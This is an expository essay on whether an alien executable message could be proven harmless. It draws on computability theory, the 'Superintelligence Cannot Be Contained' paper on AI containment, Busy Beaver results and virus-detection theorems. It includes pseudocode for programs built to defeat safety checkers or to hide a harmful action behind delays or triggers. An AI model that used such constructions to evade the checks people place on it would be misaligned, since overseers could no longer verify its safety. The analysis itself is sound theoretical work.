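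Cohen had shown that every detector gets some virus wrong, and Chess and White went further by showing that a single virus exists that all detectors get wrong. Both results are compatible with Cohen's remark about particular viruses if "a particular virus" means a program with a fixed text, since Chess and White's virus has infinitely many texts.

Chess and White did not expect their result to make much difference in practice. No user would complain if a detector raised an alarm over a program that refrains from spreading only because the detector classifies it as a virus. They thought the main immediate use of Cohen's theorem was to let people dismiss, without further study, any claim to detect all possible viruses.

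Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other tasks, including detecting when a program unpacks hidden code as it runs and detecting behaviour that occurs only after a trigger. Unpacking is relevant to SETI because a long message would probably be compressed.

### A theorem about harm to humans

The version closest to the worry about alien software comes from research on artificial intelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, define the harming problem as deciding, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Their proof uses the wrapper, with an instruction called HarmHumans() as the forbidden action:

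```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

The program HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I, then harms humans. T has no access to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T stops on I, and a procedure that could always correctly decide whether a program harms humans would solve the halting problem.

To apply this to a superintelligent machine, the paper adds Assumption 2, under which the program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine and accept every input that such a machine can. Its language must also contain at least one explicit operation that harms humans and takes a finite time. The paper states this assumption after the theorem, but the theorem's proof already uses such an operation, HarmHumans(). Whether an alien program would have one available is a separate question.

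"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that the "containment problem" is incomputable. It defines containment as a perfect filter, one that runs a program if and only if the program will not harm humans. A guard who refuses to run anything prevents harm but does not solve this problem, because the guard also blocks harmless programs. The theorem is therefore about proving that a program is harmless, not about isolating it in a sandbox.

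Alfonseca and colleagues argue that any solution must simulate the program in isolation, because deciding whether a program is harmful must not itself harm anyone. This would matter a great deal for SETI if it were true, but the proof doesn't need it. The proof works the same way whatever procedure is used to solve the harming problem.

The claim doesn't follow from their premise either. If checking must be harmless, the checker must not let the program affect the outside world, but it can still analyse the program's text. Suppose a program's first line is an endless loop and its second line is HarmHumans(). Anyone who reads it can tell that the second line will never run, whereas a checker that could only simulate it would never finish. If "simulate" just means "predict", the claim is true but adds nothing. The stronger sense would support Hippke and Learned's step from needing a computer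 to needing containment, because examining a complex program would then require running it in some sense, but nothing in computability theory implies that requirement.

Alfonseca and colleagues also state Rice's theorem too broadly when they say that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give "harm humans" as an example. Having fewer than ten states is a non-trivial property of a Turing machine, but anyone can check it by counting the states. Their main theorem is unaffected because it has its own proof.

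### Why harm is easier to confirm than harmlessness

Some undecidable questions are still semi-decidable, meaning a procedure can confirm every yes answer in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18*, which covers a textbook chapter on uncomputability, calls such a procedure a recognition method and reserves "decision method" for one that always stops.

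The question "Does this program ever perform X?" is semi-decidable, which means that if the answer is yes, a simulation will eventually confirm it. If the program takes no input, it is enough to simulate it step by step and watch for X. If it can take any whole number as input, the simulation has to alternate between inputs, because it might otherwise run forever on the first one. In round n, it runs the program for n steps on each of the first n inputs. If the program performs X at step 9,000 on the fortieth input, the simulation will find it by round 9,000. Nobody can say beforehand how many rounds will be needed.

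If the program never performs X, the simulation never ends, and the absence of X so far proves nothing about the next round. No other method can confirm the harmlessness of every harmless program without ever approving a harmful one, even with unlimited time. Suppose a method eventually approved every program that never performs X, and no others. Somebody could run it alongside the simulation, alternating one step of each. Every program either performs X at some point or never does, so one of the two would eventually give an answer. Together they would form a perfect checker for X, which the wrapper argument has shown to be impossible. People can still prove that particular programs are harmless.

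Rice found this asymmetry in the paper that contains his main theorem. He showed that a procedure can list every program whose outputs include a given number k, essentially by running all programs and waiting to see which output k. He also showed that no procedure can list exactly the programs that never output anything. More generally, if a property holds for some finite set of outputs but fails for a larger set that includes it, no procedure can confirm the property in every case where it holds. "Never outputs k" is such a property, since it holds when there is no output and fails as soon as k appears. An observer who has seen only permitted outputs can't generally rule out a forbidden one later.

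Under some definitions of harm, no general procedure can confirm even the bad cases. Adleman (1988), in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, treated a virus as a function that turns every program into an infected version, and classified the task of recognising one as Π₂-complete. This means the task is as hard as any question of the form "for every case, there is a step at which something happens". The halting problem has the form "there is a step by which the program has stopped", without the "for every case". No procedure can always confirm that something is a virus in Adleman's sense, because that requires knowing that it succeeds on every one of infinitely many programs. Nor can any procedure always confirm that something is not a virus, because that requires knowing that on some program the process never finishes properly.

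One of Turing's 1936 problems, whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, is of the same kind, and Hamkins and Nenu note that it is strictly harder than the halting problem. A single forbidden action is easier to confirm because one occurrence is enough. Recipients who want the strongest possible evidence of danger therefore have a reason to define harm as a specific action rather than a general tendency of the program.

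### What a real checker can do

Any real checking program must fail in at least one of three ways. For virus detectors, *An Undetectable Computer Virus* lists these as missing some infected files, flagging some uninfected ones, and failing to return anything. Evans points out that any one kind of error is easy to avoid on its own, since a detector can always answer "virus" to miss nothing or always answer "not a virus" to raise no false alarms.

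Antivirus companies have to balance false alarms against missed viruses, because customers get annoyed if the program keeps blocking their own files. Cohen likewise thought that people might accept some of both errors in return for catching many viruses. The recipients of an alien message would probably accept more false alarms, because they may not be able to undo the damage from a harmful program, whereas rejecting a harmless one loses them its contents, at least until somebody finds a better way to check it. They can also set a deadline and reject any program that the checker hasn't reached a verdict on by then.

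A very simple checker for X illustrates this policy. It rejects every program whose text contains the instruction for X and accepts all others. If this instruction is the only way to perform X, and programs can't add instructions to themselves, every program it accepts is safe. This holds even if a program contains an interpreter for another language, since the inner program can act only through the instructions of the outer one. The checker always finishes, but it also rejects harmless programs, such as the program that loops forever before its forbidden line.

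A better checker would spend a fixed amount of time looking for a proof that the program never performs X, then accept the program if it found one and reject it otherwise. If its rules of proof are sound, it too will never accept a harmful program, and it will accept many programs that contain the instruction for X but can never reach it.

It may seem that the contradiction that defeated Cohen's detector should defeat this checker as well. Call the checker S, and write a program to oppose it:

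```
contrary-to-S:
    if S(contrary-to-S) = safe, do X
    otherwise, stop
```

If S accepted this program, the program would perform X, which is harmful. S never accepts a harmful program, so it must reject this one. The program then stops without performing X, so S has rejected a harmless program. This is a mistake but not a contradiction, because S was not required to accept every harmless program. The same reasoning applies to any checker that always stops and accepts only safe programs. Such a checker must wrongly reject at least one harmless program, but it does not have to accept a dangerous one.

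Anyone who has followed this argument knows that contrary-to-S is harmless, and could build a second checker that accepts it along with everything S accepts. The second checker will have its own contrary program, which a third can accept, and so on. The series never reaches a perfect checker, but every checker in it is safe to rely on.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in the best case, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is misleading unless false alarms count as errors, because a checker like S never approves a harmful program. This assumes that S has no bugs, that the interpreter works as intended, and that X covers everything the recipients fear. The undecidability theorems are irrelevant to those assumptions.

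The theorems also give no estimate of how many useful programs a cautious checker would have to reject. A checker that rejects everything is safe too, so a guarantee of safety is of little use unless some interesting programs can pass. How many pass depends on how skilled the checker's builders are and how the sender wrote the programs. McConnell's simulation of a planetary system, which repeats the same arithmetic for each body at each step, might well be simple enough to pass, but a program as complex as a desktop operating system probably would not be.

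## Do the theorems apply to one particular message?

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern procedures that must be right about infinitely many programs. The recipients of an alien message have one program, or at most a few thousand. Anyone who argues from these theorems that the recipients can't certify a program as harmless has to show how a result about infinitely many programs applies to a single one, and the obvious way of doing that fails.

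### One program always has a correct checker

Whether the program in the message is safe is a decidable question in the technical sense, even if nobody on Earth knows the answer. The program either performs the forbidden action X at some point or never does. Consider two very short procedures that ignore whatever program they receive, one printing "safe" and the other "unsafe". Both always stop, and one of them gives the right verdict on this program. The same holds for any finite collection of programs. Ten programs allow 1,024 possible lists of verdicts, and one of the 1,024 procedures that print those lists is right about all ten.

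This doesn't help the recipients, who have no reason to believe one procedure over another. But it shows that undecidability isn't the source of their trouble, because undecidability would mean that no correct procedure exists, and here one does.

The theorems establish that for every checker there is some program it fails on. The argument against decontamination needs a single program that every checker fails on, and there is no such program. The two claims are easy to confuse because they differ only in the order of "every checker" and "some program". Evans blurs them when he writes that the halting proof constructs "one particular program for which no correct answer could be given." That program either stops or runs forever, so it has a correct answer, and only the procedure it was built to defeat is unable to give it.

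The theorems apply to a single message in one case, when it contains a universal interpreter that can perform X. No procedure can then determine, for every possible input, whether entering it would lead to X. But the recipients could instead ask a single question, whether any input leads to X. For such an interpreter the answer is yes, so they would know to be careful with it.

### The Cambridge response

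Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no general test can determine whether a program will harm humans. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge accepts the theorem but not the conclusion that nobody could show a particular superintelligent machine to be safe. It points out that people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its specification requires.

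Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so judging the machine would mean judging every program it might run. CSER replies that engineers could build a machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

The comparison with Pythagoras applies equally to alien programs. CSER's confidence about what happens in practice is harder to apply to them, because its examples come from people who wrote the program themselves or wanted others to be able to check it. CSER says writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". A hostile sender might make that effort, and the recipients can't ask for a clearer version.

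Some very short programs are also hard to judge, even though nobody designed them to be, as the Busy Beaver problem shows. The problem is to find the longest time a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, which requires working out which machines of that size stop at all. Mathematicians have solved it for five states but are stuck on six. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the discovery of a machine called Antihydra in June 2024 showed that any solution for six states must settle an open problem in arithmetic.

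Antihydra starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it would be astonishing if the machine stopped, but nobody has proved that it never will.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge have since used the Gemini language model to find exact rules for 11 more six-state machines, with formal proofs that the rules are correct. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), it is still unknown whether any of the 11 stops. Recipients of an alien program could similarly have a complete and correct account of how it works without knowing whether it is harmless.

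Someone may yet prove that Antihydra runs forever, so these machines don't refute CSER's claim, which is about unpredictability in principle. But they show that the recipients could encounter a program they can't judge even if no one meant them harm.

### What a sender would have to know to defeat a checker

But suppose the sender means harm. Every checker fails on some program, and the sender chooses which program to send. Could the sender choose one that the recipients' checker gets wrong?

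The standard construction is a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. To write it, the sender needs the checker or a program that always gives the same verdicts. The sender must also know how the recipients will transcribe the message, because the program must give its copy of the checker the same text that the recipients give theirs. And the recipients must not change the checker after the message arrives.

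A sender a hundred light-years away must transmit the message a century before it arrives, and the recipients may write their checker only after that. The sender has no hope of guessing the checker, for the same reason that Leech's alien hackers fail. Even a 1,000-byte checker would be one of about 10²⁴⁰⁸ texts of that length. Guessing a different text that gives the same verdicts would also work, but this hardly improves the odds unless the checker is very crude.

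David Chess and Steve White's undetectable virus of 2000 does not remove the difficulty, even though its author needs no knowledge of the detector. As the security blogger 0xjet (2024) notes, no algorithm can detect the whole family of copies, which Chess and White called a viral set, without error. The recipients only have to judge the copy they received, and the chance that its random subroutine happens to be their own checker is as small as before.

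The sender also cannot pack all possible checkers into a single program. Such a program would try every possible checker on itself and perform X as soon as one of them answered "safe". Before long it would reach the checker that always answers "safe", so the program would certainly perform X, and anyone who read it could see this.

Even a sender who somehow knew which checker the recipients used would gain nothing if it were a cautious one like S, which rejects its contrary program. The sender could cause damage this way only if the checker sometimes approved programs on weaker grounds, such as a resemblance to safe programs.

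### A program that looks for a proof of its own harmlessness

A sender who can't know the checker might still know something about the mathematics behind it. Suppose the recipients accept a program only if they have a proof of its harmlessness in some formal system T. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check whether any given text is a valid proof. The usual choice is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A sender who knew T could write this program:

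```
seeker:
    for each finite text t, shortest first:
        if t is a valid proof in T that seeker never performs X, do X and stop
```

The program has to refer to its own text, and the recursion theorem guarantees that it can. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a Turing machine of the same kind, which stops if it finds a proof that it never stops.

Suppose T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If T contained a proof that `seeker` never performs X, the search would reach that proof after a finite number of texts and `seeker` would then perform X, so T would have proved something false. T therefore contains no such proof, and the search never succeeds. Since `seeker` performs X only if the search succeeds, it never performs X and is harmless, but T can't prove this.

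Anyone who trusts T can follow that argument and conclude that `seeker` is harmless. The short argument can prove what set theory can't because it relies on T being sound, which T can't prove about itself.

It is enough to make the weaker assumption that T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If T proved `seeker` harmless, `seeker` would perform X at some step. T could prove that too, by going through the run one step at a time, so T would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, `seeker` is harmless". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove `seeker` harmless, which is impossible if T is consistent. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

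Recipients who trust T can add "T is consistent" as a new axiom, and the enlarged system proves that `seeker` is harmless. The enlarged system has its own `seeker`, which it cannot prove harmless. Recipients can repeat the step for each new `seeker`, but they never reach a system that can certify every harmless program.

Another version of the program examines only proofs of up to 10³⁰ letters and then stops. T can prove this version harmless, because following the search to its end shows that the program never performs X. But any such proof must have more than 10³⁰ letters, since otherwise the program would find it and perform X. The recipients could therefore never write out a proof of the permitted kind, although the short argument from T's soundness still works.

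### How small such a program can be

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit Turing machine that, under certain consistency assumptions, runs forever but cannot be proved to do so in ZFC. It had 7,910 states. According to the history in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, it depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman for which no proof has appeared in print.

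Later machines work more directly, listing every possible proof in set theory and stopping if one of them proves that 0 = 1. Such a machine runs forever if and only if the theory is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem the theory can't prove that the machine runs forever. (BusyBeaverWiki states its results for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the axiom doesn't affect which machines the theory can prove to run forever.) The smallest known machine had 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, when the record fell four times in eleven days, partly with help from AI models. As of early November, the smallest listed on BusyBeaverWiki is Vladimir Reshetnikov's, from 21 October, which has 215 states and a computer-checked proof. Mathematicians have determined whether every five-state machine halts, so the true minimum is between 6 and 215.

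A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a machine from 16 November with only 192 states, which stops if a different theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent, so the machine doesn't break the record.

A 215-state machine fits in about 540 bytes. It has two rules per state, and each rule needs one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction and eight for the next state, which makes 4,300 bits in total. If the sender replaces "stop" with "do X", nobody can prove the resulting program harmless within ZFC, assuming ZFC is consistent. The program is less than a hundredth the size of CosmicOS.

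The sender doesn't need to know exactly which system the recipients use. According to the wiki, a machine that escapes one theory in this way also escapes every theory of strictly lower consistency strength, so the sender can choose a very strong theory to cover all the weaker ones. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine for ZFC with an added axiom about extremely large infinite sets. A program built on such a theory is worse for the recipients than `seeker`, because they can no longer conclude that it is harmless just by trusting their own system. They would have to trust the stronger one, and if it were inconsistent, the program would eventually find the contradiction and perform X.

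But incompleteness can't hide a harmful program. A simulation can confirm any harmful action in the end, and any reasonable formal system will accept the record of the run as a proof. So if T can prove neither that a program performs X nor that it never does, the program never performs X. Every program that escapes T in this sense is a harmless one that the recipients would reject for lack of a proof. (This holds when harm means a definite action, but not under a definition like Adleman's.)

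The recipients can't use this as a test, because they usually can't tell whether T has no proof or they just haven't found it. A harmful program may also perform X only after so many steps that nobody could write out the record. A hostile sender therefore needs a program whose harm has a proof that is very hard to find, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help the sender produce one.

### Open problems as triggers

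A sender who knows nothing about human logic can still count on the recipients having unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, the program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and do X if it finds one. While the conjecture remains open, nobody can prove the program harmless, however well they understand the code. Aaronson reports in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that in 2016 Yedidia built a 4,888-state Turing machine for this search.

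The recipients can't settle this case by trusting their axioms, because nobody has shown that Goldbach's conjecture follows from the consistency of any axiom system. But nobody has shown that the conjecture can't be proved either, so it may yet be settled.

Yedidia's third machine, with 5,372 states, stops if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Until 20 November 2026, this machine would have suited a sender just as well as the Goldbach one. That day, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The non-profit that develops Lean declared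 "full confidence" in it the next day. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), several independent checking programs have also accepted the proof, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet recognised it.

If the proof stands, recipients who had rejected a program with this trigger at the start of November could have cleared it by the end of the month. They would still have had to show that the code searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, not to a slightly different statement. Similarly, mathematicians separately checked that the formal statement in Alpöge's proof matched the accepted definition.

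A sender who wants to do damage also can't rely on just any open problem. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program searches forever and never performs X. To be confident of causing harm, the sender needs a statement that it knows to be false but humans can't settle, with a counterexample small enough for a computer on Earth to reach. An older civilisation might well know such a statement. This is the most worrying of the constructions, since the sender needs no knowledge of the recipients' checker or axioms, and the program does perform X. But it depends on the sender knowing more mathematics than the recipients, not on any question being undecidable.

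### Most programs are easy, but a message is not a random program

The recipients might take comfort if hard programs were extremely rare. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013; first published in 2006) prove a result that seems ideal for this purpose. They describe a quick procedure that solves the halting problem for almost all Turing machines of a common type. "Almost all" means that the share of n-state machines it handles approaches 100% as n grows.

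These machines have a tape with a left-hand end, where they start. If a machine tries to move left from the first square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends. When a machine has a huge number of states and its rules are chosen at random, nearly every step for a long time takes it into a state it hasn't been in before, where it is equally likely to move left or right. It therefore wanders at random, and a random walk that starts at the edge is certain to fall off eventually. Half of these machines fall off on the first step, five-eighths within three steps, and about 92% within a hundred. The procedure runs a machine for at most as many steps as it has states, and by then almost every large machine has fallen off.

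The procedure succeeds because almost all random machines break down before they do anything. The proof doesn't work for the equally common kind of machine whose tape is endless in both directions. For that kind, Hamkins and Miasnikov showed only that some procedure handles at least 13.5% of large machines, those whose rules include no instruction to stop. They left open whether any procedure can handle a majority.

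They also warn that "almost all" can depend on trivial choices of definition. Suppose someone counts every text as a C++ program and treats those with syntax errors as programs that do nothing. Almost every program then does nothing, and all the interesting programs are in the tiny remainder.

An executable message belongs to that remainder. A signal that teaches a language and then uses it correctly for thousands of symbols is nothing like a random draw. We therefore can't judge the message by the share of easy programs among all programs, just as we can't judge a library book by the share of gibberish among all strings of letters. A hostile sender could choose a hard case however rare such cases were. We would need to know the share of hard programs among those that civilisations actually send, and nobody has data on that.

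### Declining what nobody can prove safe

The same lack of data counts against the claim that a message can't be cleared. Programs like `seeker` and the Goldbach search prove that hard cases exist, but they are no reason to think that a given message contains one. McConnell's plan for a message doesn't require such programs. Anyone who claims that a particular message is impossible to certify has to point to something in that message, just as anyone who claims it is harmless has to prove it.

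The recipients can try to prove the program harmless for as long as they like, and decline to run it if they fail. They don't need to know whether they failed because no proof exists, because the proof is too long, or because they weren't clever enough to find it. The theorems would be a serious obstacle if the recipients had to give a correct verdict on every program, but they don't have to do that.

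Under this policy, a hostile sender gains nothing by making a program hard to judge. A friendly sender who expects cautious readers has good reason to make programs easy to judge, perhaps by using a language designed for verification. The recipients lose nothing of value by rejecting `seeker`, which computes nothing anyone would want. They lose much more if they reject a large and useful program whose sender never imagined that anyone would ask for a proof.

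## Would running the program for a while show that it is safe?

Running the program for a while would not, in general, show that it is safe. If it performs the forbidden action X during the run, the recipients know it is harmful, but if it hasn't performed X yet, it may still do so on the next step or on an input that nobody has tried. People who doubt that anyone can clear an alien program often say that nobody could do so without running it. Alfonseca and colleagues write that strict containment of a superintelligent machine "requires simulations" of its program, and Hippke and Learned call the risks of a complex message "impossible to assess beforehand". Both phrases wrongly suggest that a run in isolation would settle the matter.

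### Delays and rare inputs

A sender can keep a program quiet for a very long time with very little code:

```
delayed:
    count from 0 to 2^64 − 1
    do X
```

A program could behave harmlessly until an eight-byte counter reaches its end. A computer that adds one to the counter a billion times a second would take 585 years to get there, and each bit the sender adds to the counter doubles the computing time recipients need to test that far.

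Rare inputs cause the same problem. Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number and performs X for only one value. Recipients who try a billion numbers at random have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it.

Reading works better than testing here, because anyone who reads either program can see X and the condition that triggers it. The sender could disguise the trigger number with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The program would apply the function to each input and compare the result with a stored value. Readers could still see that some input might lead to X, though not which one. That would be enough for them to decline to run the program, whereas testers would have noticed nothing wrong.

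### How long a tiny program can run

Some programs too short to hold a 64-bit counter run far longer than `delayed`, though nobody designed them to. The Busy Beaver problem is about such runs. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver function S(n) as the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before it stops.

| States | Size of the rules in bits | Longest run before stopping |
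|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 | 40 | 107 |
| 5 | 50 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 60 | unknown, but more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 |

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. A year later, Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof of that value. An online group, most of whose members have no academic post, worked on the proof for two years, and one contributor released it in the spring of 2024 in a form that a computer can check step by step.

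The proof sorts 181,385,789 machines into those that stop and those that don't. General methods dealt with nearly all of them, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, eventually repeats itself forever. Nobody could have discovered this by watching it run, because the repetition starts only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps of what Blanchard and colleagues call chaos.

A limited run is a test for five-state machines, because one that starts on a blank tape and is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never stop. But people know this only because researchers proved that each machine that runs past that limit runs forever, which no amount of waiting could have shown. Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002), in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, also combined running and proof, for another kind of program. They ran every candidate of up to 84 bits for up to 100 instructions, then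 proved that the ones still running would never stop.

No such test works for every size of program. Suppose there were a computable formula f(n) that was never smaller than S(n). Then we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running any n-state machine for f(n) steps and concluding that it never stops if it is still running. Since no procedure can solve that problem, no such formula exists. So if the recipients adopt the rule that an n-state program is safe once it has been quiet for f(n) steps, some program will pass the test and still be unsafe, whatever computable f they choose.

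The bound for six states shows how badly such a rule can fail. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The bound starts with 10↑↑8.1, which is slightly more than a tower of eight tens. A second tower has that many tens, and the bound is a third tower with as many tens as the value of the second. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the contributor mxdys discovered the machine that runs for longer than this in June 2025, and it was still the record at the start of November 2026. Its rules take 60 bits, fewer than the counter in `delayed`. If its last instruction were "do X" instead of "stop", no test anyone could carry out would reveal the danger.

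The unsolved machines are another example of this. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list had 1,303 unsolved six-state machines, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones. All of them had run for at least ten trillion steps without stopping. Researchers expect some, such as Antihydra, to run forever. They expect several others to stop eventually, because their arithmetic behaves something like repeated coin tosses, and the sequence that would stop them should come up sooner or later. A tester could check only whether a machine has stopped, and so far none has, so the test can't yet distinguish the two groups.

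### Real computers have finite memory

One could object that all this depends on a Turing machine having an endless tape. A six-state machine from August 2000 runs for more than 6 × 10⁹²⁵ steps and leaves more than 6 × 10⁴⁶² ones on its tape, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real computer running it would run out of memory long before it stopped. And for a computer with a fixed amount of memory, whether a program ever performs X is decidable.

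Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory, including everything in the processor that can change. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the computer has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10³⁰¹. If it gets no input during the run, each configuration determines the next, so once a configuration recurs, the computer repeats the same cycle forever. Within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, therefore, the program has either stopped or started to repeat itself, and if it hasn't performed X by then, it never will. The recipients need only a 1,000-bit counter to know when they can stop watching. If the program takes input as it runs, they have to follow every possible input from every configuration, but the number of cases is still finite.

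The objection is correct. A correct checker exists for any single program, but here the recipients could also write down a specific method today and be sure that its answer would be right.

Testers could never run the program long enough to get the answer, though. A supercomputer that takes 10¹⁸ steps a second takes about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year, enough to exhaust the configurations of 84 bits of memory, or about ten bytes. If every atom in the observable universe had been a computer this fast since the Big Bang, they would have taken fewer than 10¹¹⁶ steps in total.

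1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. A memory just large enough to hold the compressed CosmicOS, about 25 kilobytes, has about 10⁶⁰²⁰⁶ configurations. The number of configurations of a one-gigabyte memory has about 2.4 billion digits.

These figures are upper limits, and most programs will stop or repeat themselves much sooner. They also measure only the time spent waiting. A program that counts through nearly all of its memory and then performs X comes close to the limit, yet a reader can work out what it does in a few seconds. For a computer with finite memory, then, the question is whether a run can be predicted faster than it can be carried out.

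### Is there a shortcut?

The bounded halting problem is to decide whether a given program stops within t steps. Anyone can solve it by running the program for t steps, but that may be impractical, because a t as large as 10³⁰¹ takes only 302 digits to write down.

No method that works for every program can be much cheaper. Suppose somebody has a procedure quick(p, x, t), which always correctly says whether program p stops on input x within t steps. For any t, a programmer can write:

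```
contrary-t(p):
    if quick(p, p, t) = "stops in time", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

When contrary-t runs on its own text, it loops forever if `quick` returns "stops in time", which makes that answer wrong. A correct `quick` must therefore return "doesn't stop in time", after which contrary-t stops at once. That answer is right only if more than t steps have already passed. `quick` must have used nearly all of them, so in this case predicting the run takes about as long as the run itself.

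Many particular programs do have shortcuts, though. Busy beaver researchers know roughly how long the six-state record holder runs, although nobody ran it until it stopped. They understand such machines by using simulators that prove general rules about how the tape changes and then apply each rule to skip enormous numbers of steps.

The recipients may also ask whether any input of up to m bits makes the program perform X within t steps. If t is small enough to run, they can test any single input quickly, but there are about 2^(m+1) inputs to test. This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which someone with the right evidence, such as an input that leads to X, can quickly check a yes answer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

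Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete*, found the same difficulty in a much more modest task than Cohen's general problem of detecting computer viruses. In this task, the virus is already known and has a limited length, and the detector only has to recognise altered copies of it.

His proof turns a logic problem called satisfiability into a virus. The problem is to decide whether any of the 2^N ways of assigning true or false to N variables makes a formula true. The virus contains the formula, a counter that starts at zero and a mark that starts as "false". Each time the virus copies itself, it reads the counter's binary digits as one of these assignments. If the assignment makes the formula true, the virus changes the mark in the new copy to "true", and the mark stays "true" in all later copies. The counter goes up by one with each copy until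 it reaches 2^N.

For example, take the formula "(A or B) and not A". The virus tries all four choices in four generations. The one that works is A false and B true, so the fourth-generation copy has the mark "true" and the counter at 4. Now give a detector the original virus and a program with that mark and counter, and ask whether the program is one of its descendants. The answer is yes exactly when some choice makes the formula true. A detector that always answered such questions correctly and quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. (Strictly, this argument shows only that the task is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.)

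The recipients of a message have a different task, since they have no known virus to compare it with. For them too, a limit on length can make a problem decidable without making it practical. Spinellis also points out an easy way round his own result. A detector could flag every program that contains this formula and copying rule, whatever its mark. It would raise some false alarms, but the time it took would grow only in proportion to the program's length. The cautious checker S makes the same trade, rejecting some harmless programs but never accepting a harmful one.

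### The odds that a long-running program will stop

Perhaps the recipients could settle for a probability. A program that has run for a very long time without stopping may seem unlikely ever to stop. The mathematician Cristian Calude and several colleagues have tried to make this idea precise.

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, start from the fact that a program that stops also describes its own stopping time, as "run this and count the steps". The stopping time of an N-bit program can therefore be described in only a few more than N bits. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. Calude and Stay deduce that nearly every time after 2^(2N) steps, give or take a constant factor, is one at which no N-bit program can stop.

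There are only finitely many N-bit programs, so their stopping times must be sparse in an endless stretch of time, whatever the programs do. This sparseness doesn't make it unlikely that a particular program will stop. The program `delayed` performs X at a single moment, and doing nothing the rest of the time doesn't make it safe.

Calude and Stay need two assumptions to get a probability. They choose the program at random, with every N-bit text equally likely, and they choose the running time from a probability distribution fixed in advance. They call the second assumption "crucial", and their result depends mostly on it. In one of their examples, a program that has run for k steps plus a constant has a chance of less than 2⁻ᵏ of ever stopping, however long its text is. After 20 steps plus the constant, the chance is under one in a million. This follows because the distribution gives step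 i a weight of at most a constant times 2⁻ⁱ, which makes long runs almost impossible by assumption.

Calude and Dumitrescu (2018) turn the idea into a procedure in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, say 1%, and computes a single cut-off time for all programs. The user then judges that any program still running at the cut-off will never stop. Alfonseca and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that some small error rate is unavoidable.

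The 1% error rate is the share of programs that eventually stop but are still running at the cut-off, out of all programs that eventually stop. The recipients want to know what share of the programs still running at the cut-off will later stop, which can be very different. Suppose 1,000 programs eventually stop, ten of them after the cut-off, and another ten never stop. The error rate is 1%, but half of the 20 programs still running at the cut-off will stop later.

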